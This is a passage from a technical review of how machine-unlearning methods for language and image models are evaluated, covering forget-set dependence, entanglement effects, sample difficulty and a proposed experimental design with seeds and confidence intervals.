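| GPT-2, court years | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2, area codes | 0.07 | 0.94 |
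| Llama-2, email domains | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2, court years | −0.09 | 0.88 |

(The Llama-2 figures for email domains need caution, because random labels and NegGrad+ have seven of their nine scores in common, which looks like a copying error.)

A method's unlearning strength relative to the others is therefore fairly stable across forget sets, but whether the method unlearns too little or too much depends on the set.

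An equal shift can't explain NegGrad+'s results on the court cases. It had the lowest leakage on the Random set (0.024) and tied for the highest on the Minority set (−0.624), although the two sets leaked almost equally before unlearning. That difference is about ten times the estimated sampling error, but Wei and colleagues used one seed throughout, so one bad run could have caused it.

On the Llama-2 area codes, the best method also depends on the set. Langevin unlearning leaks least on the Random set, training on random labels leaks least on the Canary set, and NegGrad+ leaks least on the Minority set. Wei and colleagues recommend judging a method by its worst result across the three sets. SCRUB comes first on that measure with 0.170, but Langevin (0.180) and NegGrad+ (0.184) are too close for the order to mean much.

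### An effect of entanglement that changes sign

If two methods fail to remove opposite kinds of samples, their ranking should depend heavily on the forget set or the test questions. Shah, Hu and Le (2026) report such a case in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*. They made four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, forget either Harry Potter or the US senators of 2000 to 2010. One method, WHP, trains the model to continue prompts about the topic with generic text. The other, GA+KL, applies gradient ascent to the forget set and penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the retain set.

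Their entanglement score differs from the one for images. They built a network of the people, places and other entities that occur together in the source texts, and scored each test prompt by the entities it names:

$$E(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt names entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest figure on a list of central figures. A prompt that names one central figure and one entity two links away scores $1 + 0.85^2 = 1.72$. The score measures connections within the forgotten topic, not between the forget and retain sets.

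Before unlearning, the models recalled more of the facts behind highly entangled prompts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlation remained positive after WHP (0.16 to 0.33), but after GA+KL it was negative for both topics in all four models (−0.14 to −0.25). Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares its weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

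The reversal is in what remained after unlearning. In a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a correct answer, the slope for entanglement was 0.89 before unlearning, 0.27 after WHP and −0.57 after GA+KL. Both methods removed more from highly entangled prompts, since both lowered the slope, but only GA+KL made the slope negative.

The same regression implies that the ranking of the two methods depends on the prompt's score. If the score was standardized, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the two methods have equal predicted recall about 0.6 standard deviations below the average score. WHP is predicted to leave less knowledge on prompts below that point, and GA+KL on prompts above it.

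Other results in the paper fit the reversal poorly. Prompts that appeal to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official...") had the highest average entanglement, so GA+KL should have left less recall on them than on plain questions. Instead, recall after GA+KL was 5 to 17 percentage points higher on these prompts in all eight combinations of topic and model.

Shah and colleagues also rewrote prompts to raise or lower their scores, and present the results as causal evidence. Raising the scores of low-entanglement prompts increased recall after WHP from 11% to 69% and reduced it after GA+KL from 13% to 4%. But before any rewriting, recall after GA+KL was higher for high-entanglement prompts (37%) than for low-entanglement ones (13%), the opposite of the negative correlation in the main results. The rewrites raised scores by naming more entities, such as a specific bill instead of "the legislation",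 and these names can give the model a hint.

The experiment is therefore decent evidence that prompts and methods interact, but weaker evidence that entanglement is the reason. It varied the test prompts rather than the facts in the forget set. Rewording a benchmark's questions could cause the same problem, even if its forget set stayed the same.

### Whether difficulty belongs to the sample

These results fit poorly with the claim that difficulty is intrinsic to a sample. Feng and colleagues base this claim on finding that, among ten samples per task, different methods needed the most updates for roughly the same ones. Cheng and colleagues describe their hard set as intrinsically harder and say that the difficulty CUD captures does not depend on the unlearning method.

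Write the score of method $m$ on sample $i$ as

$$s_{mi} = a_m + b_i + c_{mi}$$

where $a_m$ is the method's general strength, $b_i$ is how easy the sample is for every method, and $c_{mi}$ is the interaction. If difficulty were entirely intrinsic, $c_{mi}$ would be zero. The choice of samples could then shift the scores, but on a shared set where higher is better it could never change the order. Feng and colleagues' other observation, that GradDiff beat NPO on some samples, implies either that $c_{mi}$ is not zero or that the reversals were noise.

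The interaction is zero only if moving from the easy set to the hard one lowers every method's score by the same amount. Methods A and B show that agreement about which samples are hard does not guarantee this. In Cheng and colleagues' results, UNDIAL lost 10.7 points and NPO lost 22.2.

Difficulty is at most a property of a sample together with a particular model, retain set and measure. Radić and colleagues note that it varies with the distribution of deletion requests and the criterion for success, and they expect unlearning to be harder when the retrained model is more sensitive to the retained data. In the experiments on popular facts, fine-tuning a model on the same facts could reverse which ones were harder to forget.

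Within those limits, the intrinsic view fits best when the methods are similar. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO all lower the probability of the forgotten text, and they keep the same order on Cheng and colleagues' three sets. The clearer reversals are between methods that work differently, such as relabelling and gradient methods in Zhao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. A ranking of similar methods is probably more reliable than one that mixes different kinds, as long as the gaps between methods are larger than the noise.

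### A design that could test the ranking

Evaluators should first state which deletion requests their evaluation is meant to represent. A company that deletes customer records on request needs the average result over its customers, while anyone who promises privacy to every individual needs the result for the worst group. If a paper reports results for easy and hard samples separately, readers can weight them by the mix they expect. In the opening example, A is the better choice for anyone who expects fewer than a third of requests to be hard.

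The forget set should consist of whole authors or topics. If questions about one author end up in both the forget and retain sets, training on the retained ones may help preserve the facts the model should forget. Several such sets are necessary, because one is rarely enough to distinguish two methods. In the example where a quarter of authors are hard, A leads by 15 points on an easy author and trails by 30 on a hard one, so its lead has a standard deviation of 19.5 points across authors. With 20 authors, the standard error of its average lead is 4.4 points, which is larger than the true average lead of 3.75.

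TOFU's 200 authors could be split into ten such sets with no overlap. Each set gives one paired difference between A and B. With ten differences, a 95% confidence interval would typically extend about 3.1 points either side of the average, just enough to exclude zero. With five, it would extend about 5.4 points. Calculating the interval from sets rather than single authors also accounts for samples in the same forget set affecting each other during unlearning.

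Cosma and Finke repeated their experiments on tabular data with five more draws of the forget set, retraining a model for each. For one of their measures, the typical standard deviation across draws reached 0.112 when the forget set had 12 or fewer samples, but was at most 0.015 when it had 1,000 or more. Individual deletion requests are often in the smaller range, where results are noisiest.

Training seeds need repeating too. For a fixed amount of compute, Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of unlearning runs for each trained model:

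$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1-\text{ICC}}{\text{ICC}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

rounded up. ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the training seed, and the $c$ terms are the compute needed for training and for one unlearning run with its tests. If both seeds contribute equally and training takes twice as much compute, the answer is two runs per model. The number of training seeds depends heavily on the method. In their image tests, an interval two percentage points wide for accuracy on the forgotten class needed one training seed for random labels, about 12 for a method called Bad Teacher and about 184 for one called UNSIR. It would be reasonable to report a wide interval for an unstable method instead of running it hundreds of times.

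The whole design is feasible for a small model on TOFU. Five training seeds and ten forget sets require five original models and 50 retrained ones, which take about nine hours to train at Lanyon and colleagues' ten minutes per model. The unlearning runs take additional time. Researchers should choose each method's settings on separate authors and then keep them fixed. Otherwise, the method tuned most on the test authors has an advantage.

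Evaluations should report scores from before unlearning alongside the final ones. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, the original Llama model's answers had a word overlap of 99.1 with the correct ones on TOFU's 1% split and 93.2 on the 10% split, so even these standard sets start from different scores. Facts that the model never knew should be removed or counted separately. When Kim and colleagues dropped questions that the model did not answer consistently, one of their automatically built forget sets shrank from 757 questions to 300 and matched the original TOFU facts better. A filter like this uses only the original model, so it doesn't favour any unlearning method.

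Results by difficulty group show whether the difference between methods depends on sample difficulty. To establish that the ranking changes, a study should show that method A leads in the easy group and method B leads in the hard group, with a confidence interval for each lead that excludes zero.

An experimenter must not use the results of a method in the comparison to sort samples into easy and hard groups. Suppose methods A and B each forget a random 70% of the samples in every run, so that no sample is really harder than another. If the experimenter calls a sample easy when A forgot it and hard when A did not, A scores 100% on the easy group and 0% on the hard one, while B scores about 70% on both. The grouping alone makes A win on the easy samples and B win on the hard ones.

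Running A again would remove the part due to luck. But if some samples are hard only for A, the hard group would still contain too many of them. CUD could have this second problem because its reference samples came from a GradDiff-style loss, though GradDiff's results on the hard set show no sign of it.

It is safer to group samples by properties fixed before unlearning, such as how often a fact appears in the training data, the length of the answer or the model's initial confidence in it. Samples could also be grouped by their results in trial runs with a method outside the comparison. Because CUD and MRD differ on which samples are hard, the experimenter should choose the main grouping before seeing results and then check whether the methods rank the same under a second one.
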